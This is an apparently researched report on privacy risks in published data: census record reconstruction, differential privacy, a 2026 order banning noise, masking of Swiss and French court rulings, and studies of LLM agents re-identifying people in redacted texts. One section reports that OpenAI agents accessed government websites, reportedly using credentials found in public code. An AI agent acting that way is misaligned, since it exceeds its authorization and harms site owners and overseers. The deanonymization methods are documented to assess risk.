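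The reconstructed records had no names, so the team searched commercial databases for people of the same sex and age on the same block. This attached names to 138 million records. The team checked these names against the confidential file and found that 52 million were correct, which is 38 percent of the names and 17 percent of the population.

Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, population researchers at the University of Minnesota, objected that the Bureau had no control group. Many guesses about a block will be right by luck. If people were spread evenly over 80 ages and two sexes, a random guess such as "female, 34" would match somebody on a block of 100 people about 47 percent of the time. Ruggles and Van Riper simulated blocks with random residents, gave everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity, and matched about 41 percent, not far below the Bureau's 46. They concluded that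 the Bureau's experiment had not demonstrated a credible threat.

This was a serious objection to the headline figure. The Bureau answered it by looking at the people for whom such guessing fails, and Abowd and colleagues set out the full answer in 2023. In 70 percent of blocks, home to 97 million people, they could prove from the published tables alone that only one set of records was possible when ages were grouped into 38 bands. Those blocks contained 3.4 million people who were the only person of their sex and age on the block and whose race or ethnicity was not the most common one there. Guessing the most common group would be wrong for all of them, but the reconstruction gave their race and ethnicity with 95 percent accuracy.

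The Bureau's argument is stronger, though its answer also makes the threat look smaller than the first announcement did. The 3.4 million people are about 1 percent of the population, and an attacker still needs a good outside list of names and ages. But they are people like the only Asian family on an otherwise white street, who may have the most reason to worry about being identified.

### Four ways to protect a table

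The Bureau has used four main kinds of disclosure avoidance. The table applies each to a block with two Asian residents.

| Method | What the Bureau does | What a reader might find | Under the 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarsening | Rounds numbers, merges categories or combines areas | "0 to 9", or a count for the whole town | Preferred |
| Suppression | Leaves the number out | A blank | Last resort |
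| Swapping | Exchanges the records of similar households in different places | "2", though the two people may live elsewhere | Banned |
| Noise infusion | Adds or subtracts random amounts | "1", "2" or "3" | Banned |

Suppression can require leaving out more than one figure. If the Bureau publishes a county's total and leaves out one town, a reader can subtract the other towns to get the missing figure, so the Bureau has to leave out a second town as well. Coarsening has a similar weakness. Cynthia Dwork's post *An American privacy emergency* (2026), which many other privacy researchers signed, gives the example of a county with two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. Publishing a headcount for the only brewery in a town would expose that business, so the Bureau merges the categories within each town and the towns within each category.

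Suppose, with invented numbers, that the published totals are 50 beer workers in North Bend, 60 in South Bend, 70 in brewing and 40 in bottling. Many different sets of headcounts fit these four totals. But Dwork's North Bend brewery is publicly owned. If its annual report gives its headcount as 38, anyone can use subtraction to find the headcounts of the other three businesses, which are 12 at the North Bend bottler, 32 at the South Bend brewery and 28 at the South Bend bottler.

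A careful official would spot this in a county with four businesses and merge the figures further. Doing that for millions of blocks and thousands of tables is much harder, and each merger makes the figures less useful. The Bureau adopted noise so that it could publish more. Swapping has protected census publications since 1990, according to Dwork, and noise has protected the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which cover local hiring and pay, since 2002. Nathan Goldschlag, an economist writing for EIG, a policy research group, explains that noise makes it possible to break those figures down by industry, place, age, sex, race and education.

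### Differential privacy

Adding noise raises the question of how much is enough. Differential privacy, which Dwork helped to invent, answers it with a limit on how much any one person can affect what gets published. A method of publishing statistics is differentially private if

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

for every choice of *D*, *D*′ and *S*. Here *D* is the confidential dataset, and *D*′ is the same dataset with one person added or removed. *M* is the publication method, which includes some randomness, so *M*(*D*) is whatever the Bureau ends up publishing. *S* is any set of possible publications, for example all those that report more than two Asian residents on the block. Pr is the probability, taken over the random noise, and *e* is the constant 2.718. The Greek letter *ε*, epsilon, is a number that the publisher chooses. When it is close to zero, the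 publication is almost equally likely whether or not the person is in the data, so it reveals almost nothing about them.

In the invented block, the true count of Asian residents is 2, or 1 if the girl does not live there. If *ε* is 0.69, *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> is about 2, and a suitable method adds a random whole number *k* to the count with probability (1/3) × (1/2)<sup>|*k*|</sup>. It adds nothing a third of the time, adds 1 or subtracts 1 a sixth of the time each, and so on.

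| Published count | Probability if the girl lives there | Probability if she does not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 2 |
| 4 | 1/12 | 1/24 | 2 |

The ratio stays between 0.5 and 2, even for the rarer values outside the table. Someone who thought it equally likely that the girl did or didn't live there could be at most two-thirds sure after reading the count.

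The noise has a standard deviation of 2. That ruins the count for this block, but hardly matters for a town with 20,000 Asian residents.

Each additional statistic weakens the protection. Ten counts that include the girl, each with the same noise, allow a ratio of up to 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024. To keep the overall ratio at 2, the Bureau would have to raise the standard deviation of the noise in each count from 2 to about 20. It therefore sets a total *ε* for each release and divides it among the tables.

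The Bureau chose a total *ε* of 19.61 for the 2020 redistricting data. In the formula, this allows a ratio of about 330 million, which is almost no guarantee. The Bureau also used a slightly looser version of the definition, with a tiny probability of failure. The formula covers the worst case, and real attackers usually learn much less, but the 2020 figures were protected more by how the noise worked in practice than by the theorem. Nick Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, argues that Bureau staff long presented the choice of *ε* as a technical matter when it was really a policy decision about acceptable risk. Hart, who leads the Data Foundation, a nonprofit that works on government data, is right, because no theorem can determine how much risk a family should bear so that a town can have better figures.

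### The order of 4 June 2026

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), or DAO 216-26, covers the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which produces national income figures. It makes accurate and objective information "a primary objective" and declares any use of noise infusion inconsistent with the department's policies. Coarsening is the preferred method for every product. The agencies may suppress figures only when the law prohibits coarsening or when coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usability.

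The order does not override any statute. The most important here is Title 13 of the US Code, which bars the Bureau from publishing anything that identifies the data of a particular person or business.

The order defines noise infusion as adding random values to certain entries in a dataset, which left people unsure what else it covered. North Carolina's state budget office (NC OSBM, 2026) complained that the order left most decisions about implementation open, including which products it applied to. The Bureau settled some of these questions in internal guidance on 31 July. According to Hart, the guidance treats swapping as noise infusion. It also bans synthetic data, meaning records generated by a statistical model, as the final protection for a published product. Staff may still use synthetic data for other purposes, such as filling in missing answers.

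The guidance also allows probabilistic rounding for some products, subject to review, but not for the 2030 census. This method might round a count of 7 to 5 with probability 0.6 and to 10 with probability 0.4, which gives 7 on average. It changes published numbers at random, as noise does, so the distinction between the permitted and forbidden methods is partly one of terminology.

### Does removing the noise make the figures more accurate?

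Supporters of the order say people should be able to trust official numbers. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says noise had raised concerns about accuracy and trust, and calls the order a positive shift. George Cook, the Bureau's acting director, told statisticians in Boston on 2 August that the Bureau would "disseminate more or less what it's collected". Bureau leaders also argued that readers can see coarsening and suppression. A reader who finds "0 to 9" in a table knows the exact count is missing, but could mistake a noisy "3" for the exact count.

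That last point is a good one, especially for people who plan schools using small-area figures, but it doesn't mean the coarser figures are more accurate. Suppose a town has 100 blocks, each with two Asian residents, and the Bureau rounds every block to the nearest ten. Every block then shows zero, and a council that adds up the blocks in a flood zone finds no Asian residents there. If the Bureau instead adds the noise from the worked example, the counts for all 100 blocks add up to about 200, with a standard deviation of 20. The Bureau could publish a separate total for the town, but it can't do this for every area that somebody might later want to study. The Association of Public Data Users likewise argues in *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) that modern methods are in many cases more accurate than rounding, and adds that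 even critics of the methods used in 2020 are worried about the order.

Small places could lose the most from the ban. APDU notes that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants, and that even county figures may become hard to publish there. Officials who need more detail could apply to work in a secure research centre, but this would be little help to a rural county with a small staff. Wang (2026) reported in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* that states could also have less new data for drawing electoral districts.

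Dwork and her co-signers make the strongest case against the order. They say it takes confidentiality back to the techniques of the early 1970s and will lead to less useful statistics, weaker protection, or both. They also consider it political, and point to the Center for Renewing America, a group founded by the White House budget director, Russell Vought. The group had complained that differential privacy would make it impossible to learn individuals' citizenship status from the census, even if the census asked about it. Dwork replies that the law already forbids the Bureau from publishing anything that would reveal this. She and her co-signers also say the department skipped legally required procedures. The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026) reports similar complaints from data users about the lack of public and expert review, but notes that internal orders of this type don't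 normally go through public comment.

The motives of outside supporters don't settle whether the policy is sound. Hart argues that accountable officials should decide how much risk to accept, and statisticians should decide how to achieve that level. On that view, the department was entitled to put accuracy first, but it went further by banning a whole family of methods, even where they would have produced the more accurate figure.

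Bureau leaders said in Boston that their interpretation of confidentiality has not changed, and that reconstructing and re-identifying people's answers remains unacceptable. If they hold to this, the order will force them to publish less detail. Michael Hawes, who chaired the session, told the audience, "There will be consequences. That's unavoidable." According to Hart's list of open questions, the Bureau has not explained how it will measure the combined risk from many coarsened tables now that it can't add up *ε*. Until it does, outsiders can't easily check whether the protection is as strong as before.

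### The American Community Survey, microdata and the 2030 census

The order applies only to new products, so the 2020 census and the 2024 American Community Survey stay as published. The survey, which asks millions of households each year about topics such as income, work and disability, is the first major product to be disrupted. At the Boston session, Bureau leaders assured statisticians they were not discontinuing any products. Two days later, on 4 August, the Bureau announced an indefinite delay to the one-year estimates for 2025. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, wrote to the Commerce Secretary on 4 September, calling the delay a direct result of the order and asking for a timely release. One-year estimates cover only places with at least 65,000 people, so the problem extends beyond small towns. The Bureau plans to finish changing the survey's methods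 by 2029, when it expects to publish the first five-year file that fully complies with the order.

The survey also produces public-use microdata, the modern equivalent of the rows in Adult. The Bureau's August article gives no separate timetable for these files. The Bureau can't protect new ones with further swapping or with synthetic values for sensitive answers, but it can still use methods such as wider age bands, larger areas and caps on reported income. It can also keep using internal files that already contain noise, provided it adds no more, so the change will probably be gradual. Files it has already released remain available.

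The Bureau had been planning to use differential privacy again for the 2030 census, according to Dwork. It now intends to release demonstration data in mid-2027 and, Hart reports, to use public feedback in decisions in 2028. The order may also affect which questions the census asks. APDU cites reports that officials have used the order to justify dropping some demographic information, and Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) warns of losses in data on race and ethnicity.

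### Protection that has to last

Federal law keeps individual census answers confidential for 72 years, so answers given in 2030 should stay secret until 2102. During that time, anyone may copy the published tables into a training corpus or an archive. Hart reports that if the Bureau detects a re-identification in a product, it still has to pull the record, but earlier copies will remain. The first release therefore has to withstand whatever software and other data become available later.

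Coarsening is weak in this respect because its safety depends on what else people know. If the North Bend brewery is still private when the Bureau publishes the four totals in 2031, and nobody outside the company knows its headcount, the totals are fairly safe. But if the brewery goes public in 2036 and reveals its 2031 headcount, anyone with an old copy of the table can work out the other three headcounts. For households, the outside facts could come from a voter file with names, addresses and birth years. Anyone who found the 50-year-old man and the 33-year-old woman from the invented block in such a file would also learn where a seven-year-old Asian girl lived, although no voter file lists her.

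Language models matter here mainly as tools for reconstructing census records and re-identifying the people in them. A model is unlikely to memorize millions of rarely copied table cells, but an AI system that can write and run code could download the tables, solve the equations and search for names. APDU lists AI among the reasons that reconstruction and re-identification have become easier. Alejandra Castillo (2026), in *Former Biden official*, makes a similar argument about AI agents collecting data now and later combining it with property records, voter files and commercial data, which she calls "harvest now, know later". She adds that the Bureau's defences were built for the computers available at the time.

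This is true of swapping and coarsening, but much less so of differential privacy. The inequality that defines differential privacy holds regardless of the attacker's computing power or outside knowledge, so a faster machine or a new database in 2060 can't weaken the guarantee. If *ε* is large, the guarantee is weak and remains so. But a statistical office that must publish data it can't recall has good reason to want this kind of guarantee, which the order prohibits.

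### OpenAI's agents and Census Bureau data

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. The agents had accessed Census Bureau data and public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission websites, according to NPR's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026). OpenAI said most of the activity it had reviewed so far was routine research, in which agents looked up public web pages to answer questions. Elliott and Huo (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge*, described the access as unauthorized and reported that the agencies said no private data was exposed.

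Castillo writes that the agents reportedly got the census data after finding login credentials in public code repositories. The Department of Commerce replied that the data was already public. That is plausible, since the Bureau gives anyone a free key to its public data service, and programmers often leave such keys in their code by mistake. If so, the agents obtained only data that anyone could have downloaded, though using somebody else's credentials without permission is still worrying.

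The incident is evidence that OpenAI's agents retrieved census data, but it does not show that OpenAI put the data into a pretraining corpus or that any model memorized it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was reviewing its agents' internet use "during training and evaluation", so some of the retrieval may have happened while a model was being trained. Even then, the model would not necessarily learn to reproduce a table that an agent looked up during an exercise.

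## Can models name the people in anonymized Swiss judgments?

A statistical office can protect people by rounding a count or adding noise, but a court can't alter the facts of a case this way, because a judgment with the wrong injury or salary no longer explains the decision. Many European courts therefore publish the facts and take out the names. How well this works depends on how many names the court misses and how easily someone can work out a name from the remaining facts. Researchers have studied both at Switzerland's highest court.

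### How the court masks a ruling

The Swiss Federal Supreme Court handles about 7,000 cases a year. *Automatic Anonymization of Swiss Federal Supreme Court Rulings* (Niklaus, Mamié et al., 2023) describes how paralegals prepare the rulings for publication in a program called Anom2. The program lists terms that may need masking, suggests a replacement for each, and shows the masked ruling alongside. Paralegals can also mark terms it missed. Strictly speaking, this is pseudonymization, though people usually call it anonymization.

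Whether a word must be removed from a judgment can depend on its context. "Zurich" has to go when it is part of the name Zurich Insurance Group, but it should stay when it means the city. Anom2 therefore combines search patterns with a small language model that classifies each term based on the sentence around it. The researchers trained several such models on 119,156 rulings that paralegals had masked. Measured against the paralegals' choices, a general multilingual model reached a recall of 83.76 percent, while a model first trained on Swiss legal text reached 92.57 percent.

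The table shows the errors each model would leave for the paralegal to correct in a ruling with 100 items to mask, calculated from the model's recall and precision.

| Software | Items missed | Harmless items masked |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 16 | 9 |
| Legal model | 7 | 8 |
| General model, masking each detected term throughout the ruling | 5 | 16 |
| Legal model, masking each detected term throughout the ruling | 5 | 19 |

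The improvement from 83 to 93 percent with legal training makes little difference once Anom2 masks every detected term throughout the document, as it already does. The models process one sentence at a time, so they can detect a name in one sentence and miss it in the next, and this step masks the missed mentions. With it, recall is 94.95 percent for the general model and 94.85 percent for the legal one. Masking throughout the document also removes more text needlessly, since software that detects "Zurich" in the insurer's name may remove the city's name as well.

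The five items still missing are harder for a paralegal to catch, because the software didn't detect them anywhere in the ruling and so gives no prompt to check them. If each item had an independent 5 percent chance of being missed, the software would catch every item in only 36 percent of rulings with 20 items. Real misses probably cluster in difficult rulings, which would raise that share, but a court could hardly publish the software's output without checking it. Niklaus and colleagues report no error rate for rulings after a paralegal has checked them.

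These figures also measure how closely the software agrees with paralegals, not how well it protects people from being identified. If a paralegal left in the fact that a witness was a 91-year-old retired lighthouse keeper, the software is marked correct for leaving it in too.

German courts face the same problem. Arbeitskreis Informationsfreiheit's *Veröffentlichung von Gerichtsentscheidungen* (2026), a report by a working group of Germany's freedom-of-information commissioners, lists several AI masking tools. North Rhine-Westphalia has used one in all its courts since March 2023, and another has been used in civil cases since December 2025. But Berlin, Hamburg and Rhineland-Palatinate are reluctant to use such tools, partly because of earlier trials. They say somebody still has to check the whole judgment by hand, so the software saves too little work to justify its cost.

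Checking a long judgment twice can take up to three hours, which helps explain why German courts publish so few. Among the state courts covered by one survey, the share of judgments published in 2023 and 2024 ranged from 1.5 percent in Rhineland-Palatinate to 5.6 percent in Bavaria. *Anonymisierung von Urteilen*, by Hürlimann and Kettiger, reports that Swiss courts also often cite the effort of masking as a reason not to publish more. Better software would therefore help the public as well as the parties, even if it can't replace the paralegal.

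### The 2023 study

A judgment with every name masked still describes the facts of the case, and a model might identify the person from those. Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) tested this in *Anonymity at Risk?*, in cooperation with the Swiss court. They compared the task to penetration testing, in which security experts attack a computer system to find its weaknesses before somebody else does.

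Researchers gave several language models 7,673 masked rulings from 2019 and asked for the missing name. Only the court knew who the parties were, so only the court could check the answers. Two small models trained on legal text together identified one person. Most of the other predictions were words already in the ruling, single letters or blank.

The result of one success in 7,673 may understate the risk, because the models most likely to succeed were barely tested. The researchers tried GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, on only 50 rulings, picking those where other models had made the most plausible guesses. GPT-4 kept answering "I don't know", even though the instructions told it to guess. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had trained it to avoid leaking personal data or making things up. These refusals don't show that the model lacked the information. None of the models could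 search the web, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training.

For a second test, the researchers looked for rulings they could link to news reports themselves. The work was slow, and they found only seven. For each ruling they collected roughly 100 related articles, then added 1,000 unrelated ones. Without the articles, no model named anyone correctly. When software picked out relevant passages and supplied them with the ruling, GPT-3.5 identified four of the seven people and GPT-4 identified five. Each model gave a full name in only one case. Both models missed the two people the researchers had found easiest to identify.

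Five out of seven is 71 percent, but with so few cases the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 29 to 96 percent. The test was also easier than a real attempt would be. The researchers chose rulings they knew were identifiable, and they used details such as the person's name to collect the articles, so the articles were certain to contain the answer. The result does show that GPT-4 could combine facts from several articles and match them to a ruling, which nobody had automated before.

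The third test used about 10,000 Wikipedia biographies with the subject's name masked. The models received only the first 1,000 characters of each, mostly paraphrased, and could guess five names.

| Model | Any part of the name correct | Weighted score | Surname correct (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| mT0, an open model | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

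The measure in the first column is loose, since "Max Orwell" counts as correct for George Orwell. The weighted score is 0.35 times that measure plus 0.65 times the share of correct surnames, so the surname figures in the last column can be calculated from the other two columns. GPT-4 got the surname right for about 62 percent of the biographies.

Wikipedia is close to a best case for naming people, because its longer biographies are about well-known people and developers commonly train models on it. But a group of the better open models scored an average of 0.33 on paraphrased text and 0.35 on the original, so they were doing more than completing memorized sentences. Larger models, longer inputs and training to follow instructions all raised the scores, and developers have since improved all three.

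Nyffenegger and colleagues concluded that the risk from language models was, for the time being, "minimal in the vast majority of cases", and hoped this would encourage courts to publish more. They also warned that search tools could increase the risk. Their conclusion was fair given the evidence in 2023, and other researchers kept repeating it. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) still described the risk for well-masked Swiss rulings as low, while noting a possible future threat.

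### Matching rulings with public databases

People could identify parties in Swiss rulings before language models could do it well. According to Nyffenegger and colleagues, Kerstin Noëlle Vokinger and Urs Jakob Mühlematter identified the companies involved in rulings in 2019 by comparing medical terms in the text with public data about drugs. Another Swiss team later did something similar with public procurement rulings, which contained project numbers that also appeared in a government database of tenders.

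Both studies identified companies, which have weaker privacy interests than patients or employees, and each worked for only one kind of ruling. Still, the court had masked the names in these cases but left in a fact that another public body had published next to the name. Reconstructing census records relies on a similar weakness.

A paralegal can learn to mask project numbers, but it's much harder to anticipate every public source that might match some detail in a ruling, especially sources that don't exist yet. Until recently, though, someone had to notice the right source and write software to match it with the rulings, which limited such attacks to researchers and determined investigators.

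### Agents that search the web

AI agents can now do much of this work. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had all linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers knew the right answers. They summarised each user's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and asked the agent who the person was. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly declined to answer for the rest.

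They also ran the agent on transcripts of interviews with scientists about their use of AI, which Anthropic had partly redacted and published. Of 33 scientists who discussed their past research, the agent named nine correctly, as far as the researchers could tell, and two wrongly. Tianshi Li had earlier identified six out of 24.

Wen and Li (2026) wanted a larger test with known answers, so in *AgentDoxx* they had a model write 822 interviews based on public facts about real people who had taken part in Reddit question-and-answer sessions. They then removed direct identifiers. Human judges could not tell these transcripts from real ones. Wen and Li tested 15 setups of various models, most of which could make up to ten web searches per interview.

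| People tested | Named correctly | Errors | Cost or time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 338 forum users | 67% | 25 people misidentified | $1 to $4 |
| 33 interviewed scientists | 27% | 2 people misidentified | $1 to $4 |
| 822 people in synthetic interviews | 47 to 48% for the five best setups | 3 to 11% of confident answers wrong for the six strongest search setups | 41 to 258 seconds for the five best setups |
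| 1,250 people in real interviews | 3.4%, or 43 people | Unknown | Not reported |

The last row comes from a preliminary study in which Wen and Li searched all of Anthropic's published interviews, including those with people in ordinary jobs. They used a fairly small model and accepted a match only if it came up in at least three of four runs, so 3.4 percent is a cautious figure. They also had no list of true names to check the matches against. Even so, the gap between 3.4 and 48 percent matters, because the people in the synthetic interviews and the forum test all had a public presence online. Lermen and colleagues say their forum profiles were much easier to identify than most.

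Wen and Li also found large differences between occupations. On average, their setups confidently and correctly named 51 percent of the professors but only 6 percent of the actors. A professor's university, subject and publications are all in public indexes and together often fit just one person, while many actors share the same film credits.

Even without web search, three of the models with downloadable weights named between 15 and 28 percent of the people, using only what they had learned in training. When two of these models could search, about half of their correct answers were names they had guessed first and then looked up to confirm. So public web pages in a model's training data can help it identify somebody in a text it has never processed before, even if it can't recite any of those pages.

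### Is the risk still minimal?

These studies tested interviews and forum posts, and nobody appears to have published the same test on Swiss rulings. The 2023 conclusion probably still holds for most of them. Many involve matters such as unpaid debts or disputed pensions, and a search agent has little to find if nobody has written about the dispute online. But the conclusion is no longer a safe assumption for every ruling. The evidence from 2026 suggests a substantial risk when a newspaper covered the case or the ruling describes an unusual career.

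When Nyffenegger and colleagues linked seven rulings to news articles in 2023, GPT-4 could make the connection once it had the right articles, but people had to spend a long time collecting them. An agent can now look for the articles itself. The newer tests also did not use the strongest models available in late 2026.

Cost offers little protection. Running an agent on 7,673 rulings at $1 to $4 each would cost about $8,000 to $31,000. This estimate is rough, since a ruling may be longer than a forum profile, but an insurer or a data broker could easily afford that amount. In the forum test, each correct name cost about $1.50 to $6.

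Wrong names would make the results less useful to such a buyer. Suppose 100 of 7,000 rulings involve someone who can be identified from information on the web, and the agent performs as it did on the forum users. It would correctly name 67 of those 100 people. But it named the wrong person for about 7.4 percent of the forum users, and Lermen and colleagues argue that this rate should also hold for people who are harder to find. At that rate, the agent would give about 510 wrong names for the other 6,900 rulings, so only about one name in nine would be right.

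This makes a bulk list of names fairly unreliable, though a buyer could improve it by keeping only the agent's most confident answers. But it does little to protect someone from an ex-husband or employer who runs the agent on a single ruling and can often tell whether the answer is right. Wrong names are also harmful in themselves, because they could link a stranger to somebody else's criminal conviction. When the right person appeared in the search results but the model gave a different answer, it usually named a specific stranger, according to Wen and Li.

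Identification has already caused harm. Nyffenegger and colleagues cite at least 18 requests for name changes over about a decade by people convicted in Switzerland whom the media had identified. Even when a newspaper has named someone, linking the article to the ruling can reveal medical or financial details that the journalist left out.

Masking more names won't stop models from identifying people. Wen and Li ran standard name-masking software over 143 transcripts in which at least one setup had identified the person. Average accuracy across 12 setups fell only from 75 to 62 percent, and the best model still named 85 percent of the people. Most of the identifying information was in ordinary phrases about a person's work, such as a role, a project and the years it lasted. Replacing true details with plausible false ones cut average accuracy to 34 percent, but a court can't invent facts in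 a judgment.

A court can make the facts vaguer instead, but this quickly damages the ruling. In an example from *GuardianAgent* (2026), people applied for leave to appeal on 1 November 1995 and got a hearing in April 1997. The strictest masking replaced each date with "a specific date", so a reader can no longer tell that they waited more than 17 months. That would be a serious loss if the case were about delay.

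It makes more sense to test rulings before publication and reserve heavy masking for those that fail. Nyffenegger and colleagues urged courts to do this regularly, and *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (2025) recommends the same for redacted documents in general. Courts are well placed to run such tests because they already know the names. They would need to be careful, since an agent's web searches can reveal details of an unpublished case to the search company. A ruling that passes could also become identifiable later, when somebody publishes a memoir or a better model comes out. But a test would catch the rulings in which people are easiest to identify, and at a few dollars per ruling it costs far less than three hours of a clerk's time.

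### When a court leaves a name in

Readers can identify someone without AI if a court fails to mask the person's name. In May 2022, a Berlin court issued a decision about a lawyer in financial difficulties who was facing enforcement proceedings. The court published it with incomplete masking that left him identifiable. openJur, a free database funded by donations, copied the decision from the state's official database. heise online's *Anonymization error* reports that the lawyer noticed after just under a year and complained to openJur, which removed his name within 20 minutes.

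He sued openJur anyway, seeking damages and an injunction under European data protection law and German civil law. The case threatened the database's existence, because the association that runs it can't check hundreds of thousands of decisions for the courts' mistakes. openJur replied that it had copied an official text unchanged and that the Berlin court was at fault.

On 9 May 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for openJur, rejecting the data protection claims because the law allows exceptions for journalism. The lawyer had argued that merely copying texts isn't journalism, but the judges read the term broadly and looked at how openJur chooses its material. It requests decisions from courts almost every day, sues to obtain some, writes its own summaries of the legal principles, and decides what to feature on its homepage. The judges added that the exception for scientific purposes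 should also apply.

They accepted that the publication had violated the lawyer's personality rights, which protect reputation and private life under German civil law, and that it could harm his career. But they found that openJur had acted justifiably, because courts are a privileged source that a publisher may trust. openJur had no duty to investigate until it had concrete reason to doubt the decision, and it acted immediately once the lawyer complained.

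The lawyer could appeal, but no appeal ruling appears to have been published. The result seems right for openJur, since the opposite rule would push free databases to close, while commercial publishers could pay for checks. However, the lawyer gets no compensation from openJur for a mistake that exposed him for almost a year. A claim against the state would be the more natural remedy. Nyffenegger and colleagues cite a Swiss legal article suggesting that the Swiss state could owe damages for poor masking.

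Other companies that republish official records can't count on the same treatment, because an official source does not by itself entitle a company to keep the data online. On 13 August 2026, a Frankfurt appeal court upheld a claim for deletion against a company that had put commercial register data on its own platform (Albrecht, 2026, *OLG Frankfurt a.M.: Anspruch auf Löschung von personenbezogene Daten gegenüber Unternehmen*).

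An AI developer that had copied the Berlin decision would be in a weaker position than openJur. It could argue that it had trusted a court, but a developer that takes every judgment in a bulk file makes few of the editorial choices that persuaded the Hamburg judges. It also couldn't match openJur's response to the complaint, because deleting the decision from its files would not change a model it had already trained.

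## France's court decisions and European data protection law

In 2016 France promised to publish nearly all of its court judgments, free of charge and for anyone to reuse. The French have argued ever since about whose names should appear in them. German courts publish only a few percent of their judgments, which limits how many people can be exposed by mistakes in masking identities. French courts remove litigants' names, but a developer training a model on the decisions must still comply with European data protection law.

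### A promise and a fight

In the Law for a Digital Republic of October 2016, France promised to publish its court decisions. Stern (2025), in *Data Politics*, traces this promise to a small group of officials who wanted the state to publish its data by default. The articles on court decisions were a last-minute amendment to a broader bill and shocked the legal profession. Until then, the government had put a selection of decisions online, and legal publishers had paid the courts for the right to publish important ones.

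The 2016 law required the authorities to analyse, before releasing decisions, the risk that someone could re-identify the people in them, including by combining the decisions with other data. Parliament replaced this analysis in 2019 with rules on what to mask, as Ludet (2025) explains in *Rapport sur l'évolution de l'open data des décisions de justice*, the report of a working group that advised the justice minister.

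Lawyers and judges disagreed about start-ups that sold "predictive justice", meaning statistics on past decisions that suggest how a similar case will end. Some business lawyers and academics supported the start-ups, while the national bar association, legal publishers and many judges resisted. Publishers stood to lose a profitable business, and lawyers outside Paris feared that only rich firms could afford the new tools. The start-up Doctrine worsened the dispute. In 2018 *Le Monde* revealed that it had requested decisions from courts using invented email addresses that resembled those of law firms and universities. Its founders blamed low-level staff.

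Judges were most afraid of being profiled. In 2016 a lawyer interested in technology published a blog post showing that named administrative judges differed greatly in how often they ruled for deportation. Judges sent angry emails within hours.

Such differences can reveal bias, but they can also reflect the mix of cases each judge hears. Suppose two judges both reject 95 percent of appeals that arrive late and 50 percent of those that arrive on time. If 80 percent of the first judge's appeals are late and only 20 percent of the second's, the first rejects 86 percent of all appeals and the second 59 percent. A ranking would make the first judge look much harsher, although both treat the same kinds of appeal alike.

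In 2019 the French Parliament passed the first national ban on reusing the identity data of judges or court clerks with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. A group of deputies and senators challenged the ban, arguing that better knowledge of judges would make litigants more equal, but the Constitutional Council upheld it.

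The ban covers named individuals, so researchers can still compare courts. However, comparing courts also compares judges when a small court has only one judge for a certain type of case. The word "effect" also matters for AI developers because a general-purpose model trained on signed judgments might answer a question about how a particular judge tends to rule, even if its developer never intended this. Ludet's group found no prosecutions under the ban, so it is unclear how a court would treat such an answer. Deleting judges' names before training is an easy precaution.

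### What Judilibre publishes

Judilibre is the free database of the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases. In July 2025 it held nearly 1.3 million decisions, including about 550,000 from the Cour de cassation, 500,000 from the appeal courts and 225,000 from the main civil courts of first instance. The courts expect to eventually add close to 2 million a year, and planned to start publishing final criminal judgments from the lower courts by the end of 2026. Anyone can search the site or download decisions automatically through a programming interface.

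Stern found that the administrative courts publish their decisions separately, in compressed folders without a search engine. Some people she interviewed thought the courts had made the data hard to use on purpose. The lack of a search engine is a bigger obstacle for citizens than for AI developers, who want bulk files anyway.

The table gives the masking rules for Judilibre as Ludet described them in 2025.

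| Information | Treatment | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Names of litigants, witnesses and other private people | Always masked | Parliament, by law |
| Other details that could identify them | Masked if publishing them would threaten someone's safety or privacy | The judge who gave the decision, or who presided |
| Names of judges and clerks | Published, with the same exception | The president of the court |
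| Company names | Published in principle, but often masked | The judge who gave the decision, or who presided |

In practice, judges almost always mask addresses, place names, phone numbers and social security numbers as well. Anyone with an interest in the matter can at any time ask a designated judge at the Cour de cassation to mask more or fewer details, and can appeal within two months. The procedure is good, but it changes only the court's copy of the decision.

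Software does the masking, and people check only selected decisions, such as sensitive ones or those where the software may have failed. At 2 million decisions a year, checking only a selection is probably unavoidable. If the software left a private person's name in one decision in a thousand, it would expose people in 2,000 decisions a year.

People who download the decisions may reuse them commercially without paying. They must obey data protection law, respect the ban on profiling and avoid re-identifying anyone. Ludet's group found that nobody traces or audits this reuse. Spain is much stricter. It publishes decisions in a format that is hard for software to process, and it gives usable files only to certain publishers under individual agreements.

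### France's response to AI

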